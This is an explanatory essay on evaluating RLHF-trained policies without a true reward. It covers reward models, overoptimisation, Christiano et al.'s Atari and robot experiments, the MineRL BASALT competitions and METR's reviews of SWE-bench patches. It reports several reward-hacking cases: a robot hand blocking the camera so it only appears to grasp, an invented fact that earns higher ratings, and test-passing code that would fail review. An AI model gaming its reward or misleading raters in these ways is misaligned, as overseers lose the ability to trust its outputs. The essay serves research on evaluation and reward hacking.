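# Evaluating a policy trained on a learned reward when no true reward is available

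## Judging a policy when nobody can write down the true reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that later actions earn more. The rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. Some rewards are easy to write down. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise. But nobody knows how to write the reward for some other tasks, such as having a robot scramble an egg, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). That reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula without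 doing what the person wanted. It is difficult to write a reward for good summaries or helpful answers for the same reason.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids the need for a reward formula by asking people which of two outputs is better. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices, and then train the policy to maximise the reward model's scores. This makes training possible, but evaluation is still difficult because developers have no score for what they wanted, only the reward model's substitute. Christiano and colleagues could measure success where they knew the true reward. Where they did not, they could only ask people to look at the behaviour, and they wrote of this second case that "this is the situation where our approach would be practically useful".

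### From comparisons to a policy

In Christiano and colleagues' version, three processes run at the same time. A standard learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more predicted reward. Software picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour, and a person marks the better clip, calls a tie, or says the two can't be compared. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the answers so far. The policy trains on the updated reward model, and its new behaviour supplies new clips.

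With language models, the situation is a prompt, the action is a whole answer, and the reward model gives each answer a single score. Developers first teach a pretrained model to answer questions instead of continuing text, then collect comparisons, fit the reward model and optimise. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model and the template for much later work, the reward model used 33,000 prompts and the final optimisation another 31,000. Developers differ in how often they repeat the process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes fitting the reward model once, on a fixed dataset, as common practice for language models, whereas Lambert reports that leading models by 2026 go through many rounds. Developers now also train heavily on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. This leaves preference training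 to cover the qualities that no program can check, which are the hard ones to evaluate.

Raters supply choices and the optimiser needs numbers, so something has to convert one into the other. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater choosing output A over output B depends only on the gap between their scores:

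P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two outputs have equal scores, the predicted preference is an even split. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e^-1), or a 73% preference for the higher-scoring output; a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities match the recorded choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scoring output and 1.31 if the rater chose the other. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted preference at 95% for any gap.

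A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change them. A reward of 7.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and average rewards from two separately fitted models are not comparable.

Optimisation normally starts from a policy that already writes decent text, and developers use the KL divergence to measure how far training has moved it. To estimate the divergence, they sample outputs from the trained policy, divide each output's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy, and average the natural logarithms of those ratios. Identical policies have a KL divergence of zero. If every sampled output had become ten times as likely, the estimate would be 2.3. Most training objectives subtract the KL divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the reward, so a large β keeps the policy close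 to its starting point.

Best-of-n uses the same reward model without further training. The developer samples n outputs from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n selects more strongly for high scores, but according to Lambert, reinforcement learning usually moves much further from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n does.

### Three rewards and the gaps between them

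Suppose a news article reports that a town council has postponed its vote on a new bridge. One summary states this drily. A second summary reads better and opens with confidence, but it falsely adds that the council approved the bridge by seven votes to two.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that people casually call "the reward". The intended reward, R*, is how well an output does what people actually wanted, and by that standard the dry summary is better. Establishing R* typically takes experts with no time limit, often several of them, which is too expensive to do at scale. The human rating, R_human, is a real rater's judgement, made with limited time, knowledge and attention. A rater who has three minutes and never opens the article may well choose the summary with the invented vote. The training reward,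 R_train, is the score that training optimises, normally the reward model's output.

Suppose first that the raters open the article and choose the dry summary, but the reward model scores the invented one higher because fluent summaries won most of the comparisons in its data. The reward model has mispredicted the raters. More comparisons may well fix this error, and anyone who shows the outputs to a new group of equally careful raters will notice it.

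Now suppose the raters believe the invention. The reward model scores the summary containing it one point above the dry summary and correctly predicts that 73% of raters will prefer it. More comparisons from the same kind of rater will only train the reward model to reproduce their mistake more precisely, and a new group of such raters will make the same mistake. Someone has to check the summary against the article to find the error. Wen and colleagues consider this failure more harmful than one people can recognise, because people can reject an output they know is bad.

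### What a rising training reward shows

The training reward nearly always rises during training because the optimiser is designed to raise it, and the optimiser does this equally well whether or not the reward tracks R*.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example of the danger, which we can apply to the bridge article. Before training, the policy writes an accurate summary 49% of the time, a vague one 49% of the time, and the polished invention 2% of the time. Their intended rewards are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% intended reward and 40% a spurious component, which could be polish. If the spurious component is 0 for the first two summaries and 1 for the invention (values chosen for illustration), the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

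On ordinary output this reward model looks sound. In 98% of cases the policy writes one of the first two summaries, and the scores rank those two correctly. Optimisation changes the mix. Under the standard objective, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β). Loosening the leash step by step then gives these averages:

| β | KL divergence | Share of inventions | Training reward | Intended reward |
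|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 3.05 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The training reward improves in every row. The intended reward improves at first, because the policy drops its vague summaries, then falls well below its starting level as the policy invents more. A developer who sees only the training reward cannot tell the best policy in the table from the worst. The KL divergence does not identify the best policy either, because it measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, not when the intended reward stopped improving.

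Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the training reward keeps rising but the intended reward falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds this pattern across model sizes and training methods, including methods that don't train a separate reward model. Researchers have measured it both with human raters and with a large reward model standing in for them.

Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, so a held-out set exposes the problem. An overoptimised policy earns higher scores from the reward model even on new prompts, but the score itself is faulty, so running the same reward model on fresh prompts will not reveal the problem.

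### Whose fault is a bad policy?

If the training reward can't show whether a policy is good, the obvious alternative is to look at what the policy does. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call training a policy on the learned reward and then examining its behaviour the rollout method. They point out that this method can make the learned reward look better or worse than it is.

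A policy may behave badly because the reward model is bad or because the optimiser failed to maximise a good one. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) note in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that it is often unclear which has happened. The training reward can help check the optimiser. If best-of-n finds outputs that score far above what the trained policy usually produces, the optimiser has not fully maximised the reward. If the policy scores very highly and people still dislike its outputs, the more likely cause is the reward model or the raters whose judgements it was trained on.

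A policy can also behave well when its learned reward is wrong, so good behaviour is weaker evidence for the reward than it seems. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. While the policy can reach A, it goes there and the user is satisfied. If it can't reach A, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

Michaud and colleagues found a real case in a simple grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal block in one of two corners. The learned reward matched the true one closely on the training data. By editing the images by hand, the researchers found that the learned reward was high whenever no goal block was visible, rather than whenever the agent reached the goal. In training, the block was hidden only when the agent was standing on it. When the researchers deleted the goal from the image, the learned reward was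 close to 1, as if the agent had arrived. A policy trained on this reward still did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even after the researchers added a second goal. They point out that if the grid had contained an object that removed the goals, the learned reward would have sent the agent straight to that object instead.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows that a policy trained alongside its reward model can perform well even when the finished reward model fails to train a new policy from scratch. Anyone who plans to reuse a reward model should therefore test it by training a new policy with it.

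Gleave and colleagues devised a distance between reward functions that can be used to inspect a reward model directly, without training a policy. Showing that a learned reward is right still requires the true reward for comparison, and people learn rewards precisely where they cannot write the true one down. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend evaluating both the policy and the reward model, and add that a good policy often does not need a perfectly accurate reward model. In practice, most evaluations rely on people looking at outputs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes that such evaluations depend on the same human approval that supplied the training signal.

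### Reliability, validity and the available yardsticks

Reliability and validity, two terms from measurement theory, help in judging any substitute for R*. A measure is reliable if repeated measurements agree, and valid if it measures the intended thing. If ten hurried raters all choose the summary with the invented vote, their verdict is highly reliable but not valid, and adding ten more hurried raters would increase only its reliability.

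In a study by Wen and colleagues, students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The correlation between one rater and another was 0.63, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between the raters and actual correctness, defined as passing a full set of tests, was only 0.49. If the raters had made only random errors, a correlation of 0.63 with each other would imply a correlation of about 0.79 (its square root) with actual correctness. This calculation is rough because the ratings used a coarse five-step scale, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the raters were making some of the same mistakes.

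Researchers and companies have tried at least nine yardsticks on policies of this kind, and they differ in which of the three rewards they get closest to:

- In Atari games and simulated robot tasks, experimenters hide the built-in score during training and consult it afterwards, so they know R* exactly.
- In Minecraft and in coding tasks, people write a rule or test to stand in for R*, such as a count of milestones or a test suite.
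- For summaries of Reddit posts, people choose between the policy's summary and another one, which measures R_human.
- For InstructGPT, OpenAI also asked raters who had produced none of the training data, to see whether the gains extended beyond the original raters' tastes.
- In simulated-rater experiments, a large fixed reward model plays the part of the human raters, which gives the experimenters a known truth to measure against.
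- Reward-model benchmarks leave the policy out and count how often a reward model picks the better of two outputs.
- In question answering and programming, researchers compare human approval with known correct answers, and so measure the gap between R_human and R* directly.
- Companies collect ratings from the users of a released product, a signal that figured in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.
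- Chatbot Arena gathers public votes on pairs of anonymous answers, while AlpacaEval uses a language model as the judge.

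## Atari games and simulated robots with the true score hidden

The simplest way to test training on human preferences is to use a task that already has a score and hide that score until training ends. Christiano and colleagues relied on this method for most of their 2017 paper. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, research on learning from preferences dates back to 2011, but later work often cites the 2017 paper as the origin of RLHF.

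The quantitative tests assume that the hidden score generates the preferences, so a person always prefers the clip that earns more of it. The agent should then score almost as high as one trained directly on the score. For goals with no score, the researchers write the goal in ordinary language, ask a person to judge how well the behaviour fulfils it, and publish videos.

### How the experiment worked

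The quantitative tests covered seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks, such as hopping, swimming and balancing a pendulum. Contractors made 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. Each comparison took three to five seconds, for a total of between 30 minutes and five hours per task.

Hiding the true score from the agent also means removing clues to it. Atari games display the score on the screen, so "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" blacked it out, along with the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game. Many robot simulations also stop when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad. The paper replaced these early endings with a penalty in the hidden score, so the agent had to learn about falling from the comparisons.

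The experimenters then compared three agents. One learned from people, and another learned from a synthetic oracle, a program that answers each comparison by checking which clip earned more of the hidden score. The third trained on the score itself in the ordinary way. Comparing the agents helps to locate a failure. If the oracle's agent does worse than the agent trained on the score, the problem is in learning from comparisons, since the oracle makes no mistakes. If the agent trained by people does worse than the oracle's agent, the likely cause is the people's answers or how the experimenters collected them.

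### Results by task

On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 oracle comparisons they did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward gave more useful guidance along the way. Human answers were usually a little less effective than the oracle's, ranging from half as efficient to equally efficient depending on the task.

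The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human feedback clearly beat the oracle. Contractors were told to look first for a robot standing upright and to use speed to the right only as a tiebreaker. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but a less useful one. Because the raters applied a somewhat different standard from the true reward, the agent scored higher on it.

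The Atari results were more mixed. In BeamRider and Pong, the oracle's agents matched or came close to ordinary training with only 3,300 comparisons. In Seaquest and Qbert they approached it more slowly, and in SpaceInvaders and Breakout they never caught up. Human feedback did about as well as the same number of oracle answers or slightly worse, and often did about as well as 40% fewer. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" lists human error, disagreement between contractors and uneven working hours as possible reasons for the shortfall.

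In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained by people beat the standard algorithm trained on the real score. An agent that steers at random hardly ever overtakes a car, so the game's own score gives it almost nothing to learn from, whereas the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, although the agent trained on the oracle's answers eventually played about as well as one trained on the score. The human answers were therefore probably the problem, and "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" suggests that short clips of Qbert may be hard to judge.

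Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, while the comparison curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on the games. An author, rather than a contractor, gave the feedback for two of the robot tasks. The wins on Ant and Enduro have plausible explanations, but one run each is weak evidence of how large the wins are.

A known score also lets readers who know the game check the researchers' own descriptions. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in Qbert and Breakout. But the paper lists Breakout among the games where the oracle's agent improved substantially, reaching a score of 20, or 50 with enough comparisons.

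### Pong without fresh feedback

The authors also removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. In one ablation, they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training instead of throughout. On Pong, where a player scores by hitting the ball past the opponent's paddle, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves.

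The oracle answered every comparison in this test, so rater error can't explain the result. The problem was which clips the reward model was trained on. An untrained Pong agent loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably contained many missed balls and few winning shots. Leike and colleagues explain that as the agent keeps exploring, the reward model has to estimate the value of situations on which it has received no feedback, and can overestimate it. The agent then pursues the situations the model overestimates.

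A rater might not have noticed the problem from the clips alone, although the score shows at once that the agent isn't winning. The contractors' instructions for Pong cover only getting the ball past the opponent and not letting it past one's own paddle. Neither happens in a clip of under two seconds from the middle of a volley, and the agent looks competent.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that developers need to collect feedback during training, so that people can correct strange behaviour as it appears. Developers who fit a language model's reward model only once also risk strange behaviour, although a KL penalty reduces that risk.

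### The backflip

The paper's most famous result was training Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips, a task with no standard reward. The researchers answered 900 comparisons themselves in under an hour, while the agent built up about 70 hours of simulated experience. The paper reports that the robot learned to consistently flip, land upright and repeat. The researchers also used 800 comparisons to train a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to train an Enduro driver to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. The driver did this for "a substantial fraction" of the episode but got confused when the background changed.

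The evidence for all three is the authors' description and videos. The same people defined the goal, trained the agent and judged the result. This is less of a concern for a backflip, because anyone can recognise one on video. But the video shows only selected attempts, so it doesn't show whether the robot succeeds "consistently".

A hand-written flip counter could have tested that claim. It would add up the torso's backward rotation and count one flip for every 360 degrees, provided the robot landed on its foot with its torso near vertical. It could then report how many of 100 attempts succeeded, using the same criteria for every policy. The landing rule would exclude a robot that rolled along the floor, but the program would still score a clean flip the same as one with a flailing leg and a lucky landing.

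The team did write a reward by hand for comparison. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the formula, which took two hours to write:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

This formula has no term for landing. If we ignore its last two terms, a robot that spins at 4 units while 1.5 units off the ground earns 4 × 1.45 = 5.8. If it tumbles at 5 units while only 0.6 off the ground, it earns 5 × 1.18 = 5.9, slightly more for what most people would call a worse flip. A robot trained on the formula did flip, but OpenAI found the result "a lot less elegant" than the one trained on human feedback. People judged that difference by eye, and counting flips would not have revealed it.

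Watching a policy's behavior can also mislead. In the same post, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. A published video from that camera would have misled viewers just as the clips misled the raters. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. A program that checked for contact between hand and object would also have caught the problem, so it makes sense to use both video and a programmed check when a task allows them.

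### Does success with a hidden score carry over?

The paper argues that a method that recovers hidden scores on known tasks should also work on tasks that have no score. This is somewhat plausible for the backflip, which used the same settings as the earlier tasks and about as many comparisons. The earlier tasks also included training Hopper to move forward, so the backflip changed little except the goal.

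Tasks with a known score are not a random sample, because each is a task for which someone managed to write a score. All the robot rewards were simple quadratic formulas of quantities such as position and speed, and according to the paper, a simpler method would have been enough for those tasks alone. Goals that nobody can write down may well be harder for a reward model to learn.

The contractors also received instructions that came close to stating the true goal. For Hopper, they were to favour movement of the robot's centre to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. For the games, they read a short list of good and bad events and had to play for five minutes before rating. The experiment therefore tested whether comparisons can convey a goal that raters already understand. It didn't test whether raters could recognise a good result without such guidance, which is the harder part of judging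 a summary or a piece of advice.

The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" removed these penalties on the grounds that people can't see torque in a video, so rewards that include it represent human preferences poorly. This was sensible, since raters couldn't have taught the agent to avoid something they couldn't see. But it means that even the "true" reward was adjusted to what people can judge.

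Suppose two gaits look alike and move equally fast, but one uses twice the torque. On a physical robot, that gait would waste energy and wear out the motors. It would score lower under the original reward, but a rater would judge the two gaits equal, and they would score the same under the adjusted reward. Removing the penalty also removed a gap between the intended reward and the human rating. The summary with the invented council vote is an example of the same kind of gap. High scores on the adjusted tasks therefore don't show how well the method handles faults that raters don't see.

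### Simulated and real raters in later studies

Later researchers often used only the oracle, without human labelers. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference learning, explains that nobody has access to a real person's reward function, whereas a simulated person's preferences come from a known one, which makes scoring exact and experiments fast. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms on people other than the studies' own authors.

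*SENIOR* (2025), a robotics study, describes using a scripted rater as giving an upper limit on performance. That is a reasonable first guess, but it does not hold for the Ant task.

Direct comparisons between human and simulated raters mostly find modest differences. In a 16-person study, Muslimani and Taylor's method did about as well with human raters as with simulated ones at swinging up and balancing a pole. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested one method on seven datasets with both kinds of rater. Its average score was 78.6 with simulated raters and 75.5 with human ones.

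That average obscures a large drop, from 108.1 to 90.8, on a dataset of recordings from a two-legged walker. The authors call the decline on the walker tasks slight, but the same learning algorithm averaged 100.7 on that dataset when they set every reward to zero, presumably because half the recordings came from an expert and imitating them was enough. The human answers seem to have added nothing on this dataset and may have lowered the score, although scores vary enough between runs to leave some doubt.

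Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, labelled the paths of an agent moving around a room and found that their labels differed from the simulated ones 30% of the time. They mainly blame the hand-designed reward, which rejected paths that came close to a target but stayed outside it. The learned skills still looked similar.

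In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), five volunteers compared clips of a robot arm opening a window, with each clip's true total reward shown above it for reference. In comparisons like the one the paper illustrates, most volunteers still chose the clip with the lower total, because motion that scores well can look clumsy or indirect.

In another of Cao and colleagues' results, disagreement rates well below 30% did severe damage. On a button-pressing task, randomly reversing 10% of a scripted rater's answers cut an existing method's success rate to 16%, and reversing 15% cut it to 2.3%. The tasks and methods differ too much for a direct comparison with the 30% rate. It probably matters a good deal whether raters depart from the score on borderline cases or on obvious ones, and random reversals affect both.

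Researchers now often add artificial flaws to simulated raters. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts several from *B-Pref*, including random mistakes and giving too much weight to the end of a clip. These flaws all distort the answers of a rater who wants what the score measures, so none of them represents a person who would rather see graceful movement.

This complicates the use of a hidden score even when real people give the feedback. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked eight people to rate clips of simulated robots. The participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores, yet the policies trained on their ratings scored only slightly below those trained on simulated ratings. All of these scores came from the environment's own reward. If people want something that this reward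 leaves out, a policy could score lower because it does what they want, and the score alone can't distinguish that from the effect of bad ratings. To tell the two apart, someone would have to show the raters the finished policies and ask whether they behave as the raters wanted.

Human judgement can also produce a better training signal than an expert-designed reward, as it did in Enduro. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a reward learned from the pooled votes of 50 people outperformed expert-designed rewards on the more complex tasks.

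For goals without a score, the evidence is still often a visual judgment, as with the backflip video. In *LEMUR* (2026), the authors acted as two teachers for a simulated running robot, one who wanted speed and one who wanted calm, low-effort motion. They judged the resulting gaits by eye, and they present the experiment as a feasibility test that leaves open how non-expert teachers would behave.

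## Hand-defined measures of success in Minecraft and coding tasks

The MineRL BASALT competitions, held in 2021 and 2022, used tasks with no built-in score. Teams submitted agents for four tasks in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build in a world of blocks: find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, pen a pair of farm animals beside a village house, and build a new house in the village's style without damaging the village. The organisers picked these tasks because reward functions for them would be hard to write.

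In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) also chose Minecraft because Atari games and simulated robot environments reveal part of the goal even without a reward. In many Atari games, an agent that plays wrongly soon dies or gets stuck, so agents driven only by curiosity tend to score well without receiving a reward. But a Minecraft agent that is supposed to make a waterfall can ignore the task and wander until its time runs out.

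Teams could use any training method, and many built on an agent that imitated recordings of human players. The competitions are therefore better evidence about how to judge behaviour without a score than about how well learned rewards work.

### From pairs of videos to a ranking

The organisers ran every agent from the same set of starting points and recorded each attempt. A judge read the task description, watched two agents' attempts from the same starting point, and chose the better one or called a draw. In 2022, judges also answered narrower questions, such as which player took the better picture of the waterfall.

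A rating system called TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for Xbox Live, turned these choices into scores. It describes each agent's skill by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which is the uncertainty about that skill. An agent's performance in a match is its skill plus some random noise, and the better performance wins. After a match the winner's mean changes as follows, in the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives:

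new μ_winner = μ_winner + (σ_winner² / c) × v(t)

Here c = √(2β² + σ_winner² + σ_loser²), where β is the size of the noise. The value t is the winner's mean minus the loser's, divided by c. The factor v(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t divided by the area under the curve to the left of t, so it is larger when the win is more surprising. The loser's mean falls by the same formula with the loser's σ in front.

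New players start with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.33, according to *The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Online Free-for-All Games* (2020). If two new agents meet and β has its usual value of 4.17, then c is 13.2 and v(0) is 0.80. The winner's mean rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both standard deviations shrink to 7.2. If a new agent instead beats an established one with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 0.7, a typical figure in the 2021 competition, the new agent's mean rises to 32.7. The established agent's mean falls by only about 0.05, because many earlier matches support its rating. Under Elo, by contrast, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser gives up.

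For the final ranking, the organisers took each agent's rating on a task, subtracted the task's average rating, and divided by the spread of the ratings, or by 1 if the spread was less than 1. They then averaged each agent's results across the four tasks. Without the minimum divisor of 1, tiny differences on a task that every agent failed could have decided the competition.

### What the organisers found

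*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), reports the results for 2022. Two expert human players averaged 2.43 and 2.17. The winning team, GoUp, scored 0.73, compared with −0.32 for the organisers' imitation baseline and −1.35 for an agent that acted at random. GoUp trained image-recognition models to spot features such as caves and animals, and scripted much of the rest, including fixed sequences of moves for building walls and doors. Two teams that worked on rewards learned from human preferences, KAIROS and KABasalt, finished slightly below the baseline.

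The order of closely matched agents is less certain. The top three teams in 2021 scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) concede in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that a second evaluation might have ranked them differently. The scores also depend on which agents took part, so scores from different years are hard to compare.

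One of those three teams, NotYourRL, trained a reward model on comparisons labelled by rule instead of by hand. The rules ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training the agent on it brought no visible improvement, and the team left it out of its entry. The model probably learned to recognise a human player but not much about waterfalls or houses.

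For the 2022 judging, the organisers recruited online workers with strong records, gave them a Minecraft quiz, and made them justify every choice in writing. They still discarded 417 poor answers, which left 3,049 from 65 workers. Judges called a draw in 28% to 44% of matches, depending on the task, compared with 80% in 2021. The organisers caution that the switch to a different pool of workers may explain the drop. The judging cost $14,849, or about $4.90 per usable comparison.

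### A rule for the waterfall

A cheaper check could start from two yes-or-no questions on the judges' form: whether the player created a waterfall, and whether the video ended with the player looking at it. A program that can read the game's internal state might award:

- one point if the agent empties a water bucket and the water falls at least five blocks;
- one point if some of that water is on screen when the episode ends.

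Suppose an agent uses its pickaxe to break open the side of a mountain lake, then steps back and frames the whole waterfall against the valley. Most judges would call this a success, but the agent scores zero because it never emptied a bucket. Another agent empties its bucket over a ledge, turns to face bare rock, and ends the episode with only a sliver of water in the corner of the screen. It earns both points even though the picture is poor.

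Something like the second case happened in 2022. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report in *BEDD*, a dataset built from that year's judgements, that GoUp's agent created waterfalls at a rate close to the human players' but struggled on every other criterion, including the choice of location and the quality of the picture. The requirement that the agent make the waterfall itself also matters, because a looser rule that accepted any waterfall on screen would have rewarded the 2021 baseline agent, which learned to walk up to waterfalls but seldom made one.

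More conditions would fix these particular cases. For example, the program could accept water released by digging and require the waterfall to fill a tenth of the screen. But the task asked for a "beautiful waterfall" and a "scenic picture", and counting blocks or pixels can't determine whether a waterfall is beautiful or a picture is scenic.

A rule that is poor evidence of success can still be good evidence of failure. An agent that never released any water has failed, however well it moved. Milani and colleagues use simple counts in the same way. An agent that never places a block can't have built a house, and the number of right mouse clicks roughly tracks the number of blocks placed. They warn against training on such counts, because an agent could raise them just by clicking. An agent can also satisfy some measures by achieving nothing. The random agent should do well on avoiding harm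 to the village, and they advise researchers to expect it to do badly on everything else.

### What hand-defined measures do well

A thousand human comparisons at $4.90 each cost nearly $5,000, whereas a program can score a thousand episodes for little more than the cost of running the game. This difference matters most during development. The 2021 public leaderboard attracted too few votes, and its ranking was completely different from the final one, so teams had no good way to tell whether a change had helped. With the waterfall rule, they could at least have checked within minutes whether their agent was making more waterfalls.

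The organisers added a task of this kind in 2022. Agents had to obtain a diamond shovel, and they earned points for each new item on the way, with 2,048 points for the shovel. These points measure partial progress, but someone still has to decide how to combine scores from different attempts. The organisers counted only each agent's best score out of 20 attempts, which was reasonable for an introductory track. Under this rule, an agent with a 20% chance of finding a diamond on each attempt would get credit for a diamond about 99% of the time, even though it fails on most attempts, which an average would have shown.

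A program also gives the same recording the same score every time, and the score doesn't depend on whether the agent moves like a person or on a judge's taste in waterfalls. It can check facts that a video hides, as with the robot hand that only appeared to be holding an object. These advantages don't make the measure valid, but its mistakes are unlikely to be the same as the judges'.

### A navigation agent judged both ways

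*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison between metrics and preferences. The researchers trained a simulated off-road robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. People made 350 comparisons between clips and marked the reasons for their choices, such as a shorter path or a safer distance from obstacles. The policy was then trained to maximise a hand-written task reward plus a small multiple of the reward model's score.

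The researchers fitted the reward model in four ways: to preferences alone, with the reasons added, with a penalty that kept the learned reward small and smooth, and with both. Three annotators then compared the resulting paths without knowing which policy had produced them. These are the results with the larger weight on the learned reward:

| Reward model fitted to | Obstacle clearance | Path length | Success rate | Preferred by annotators |
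|---|---|---|---|---|
| preferences only | 1.78 | 11.72 | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| preferences and reasons | 2.01 | 11.65 | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| preferences, with penalty | 2.05 | 12.04 | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| preferences and reasons, with penalty | 2.18 | 11.20 | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Success rate and human preference ranked the four policies in the same order. With the smaller weight, the two rankings differed only in the top two places, where the annotators' preferences were about one point apart. Path length was a worse guide to human preference, since the annotators' favourite policy in the table took the longest route.

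The success rate and the preference rate agree much less on the sizes of the differences than on the order. Adding reasons raised the success rate by only 3 points but the preference rate by more than 43, so the annotators were responding to something that the success rate mostly didn't measure. Obstacle clearance also improved, which may explain part of the gain in preference.

Three annotators and four test scenes are a small sample. The metrics also overlap with the training signal, because the task reward included a bonus for progress towards the goal and penalties for collisions and closeness to obstacles. A good success rate shows that the learned reward didn't ruin the policy's performance on the task, but it isn't independent evidence that the policy does what people want.

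### Code that passes its tests

Developers often train coding agents directly on tests, without a learned reward. The hand-defined measure is then the training reward, and human review becomes the outside check.

SWE-bench Verified, long a standard coding benchmark, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before a human fixed it. The agent passes if its change satisfies hidden tests, some of which check the fix while others check that everything else still works.

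METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared such tests with human review. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's proposed changes and found none ready to merge into the project as written. Only four of the 15 had passed the human-written tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. The reviewers estimated that these four needed an average of 26 minutes of repair.

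A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, which suggests that expert review is noisy too, as were the students' verdicts in Wen and colleagues' programming study.

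METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 points below the test score on average, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would have failed review. Maintainers rejected some for poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. The agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor could. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, so the gap may well have changed since.

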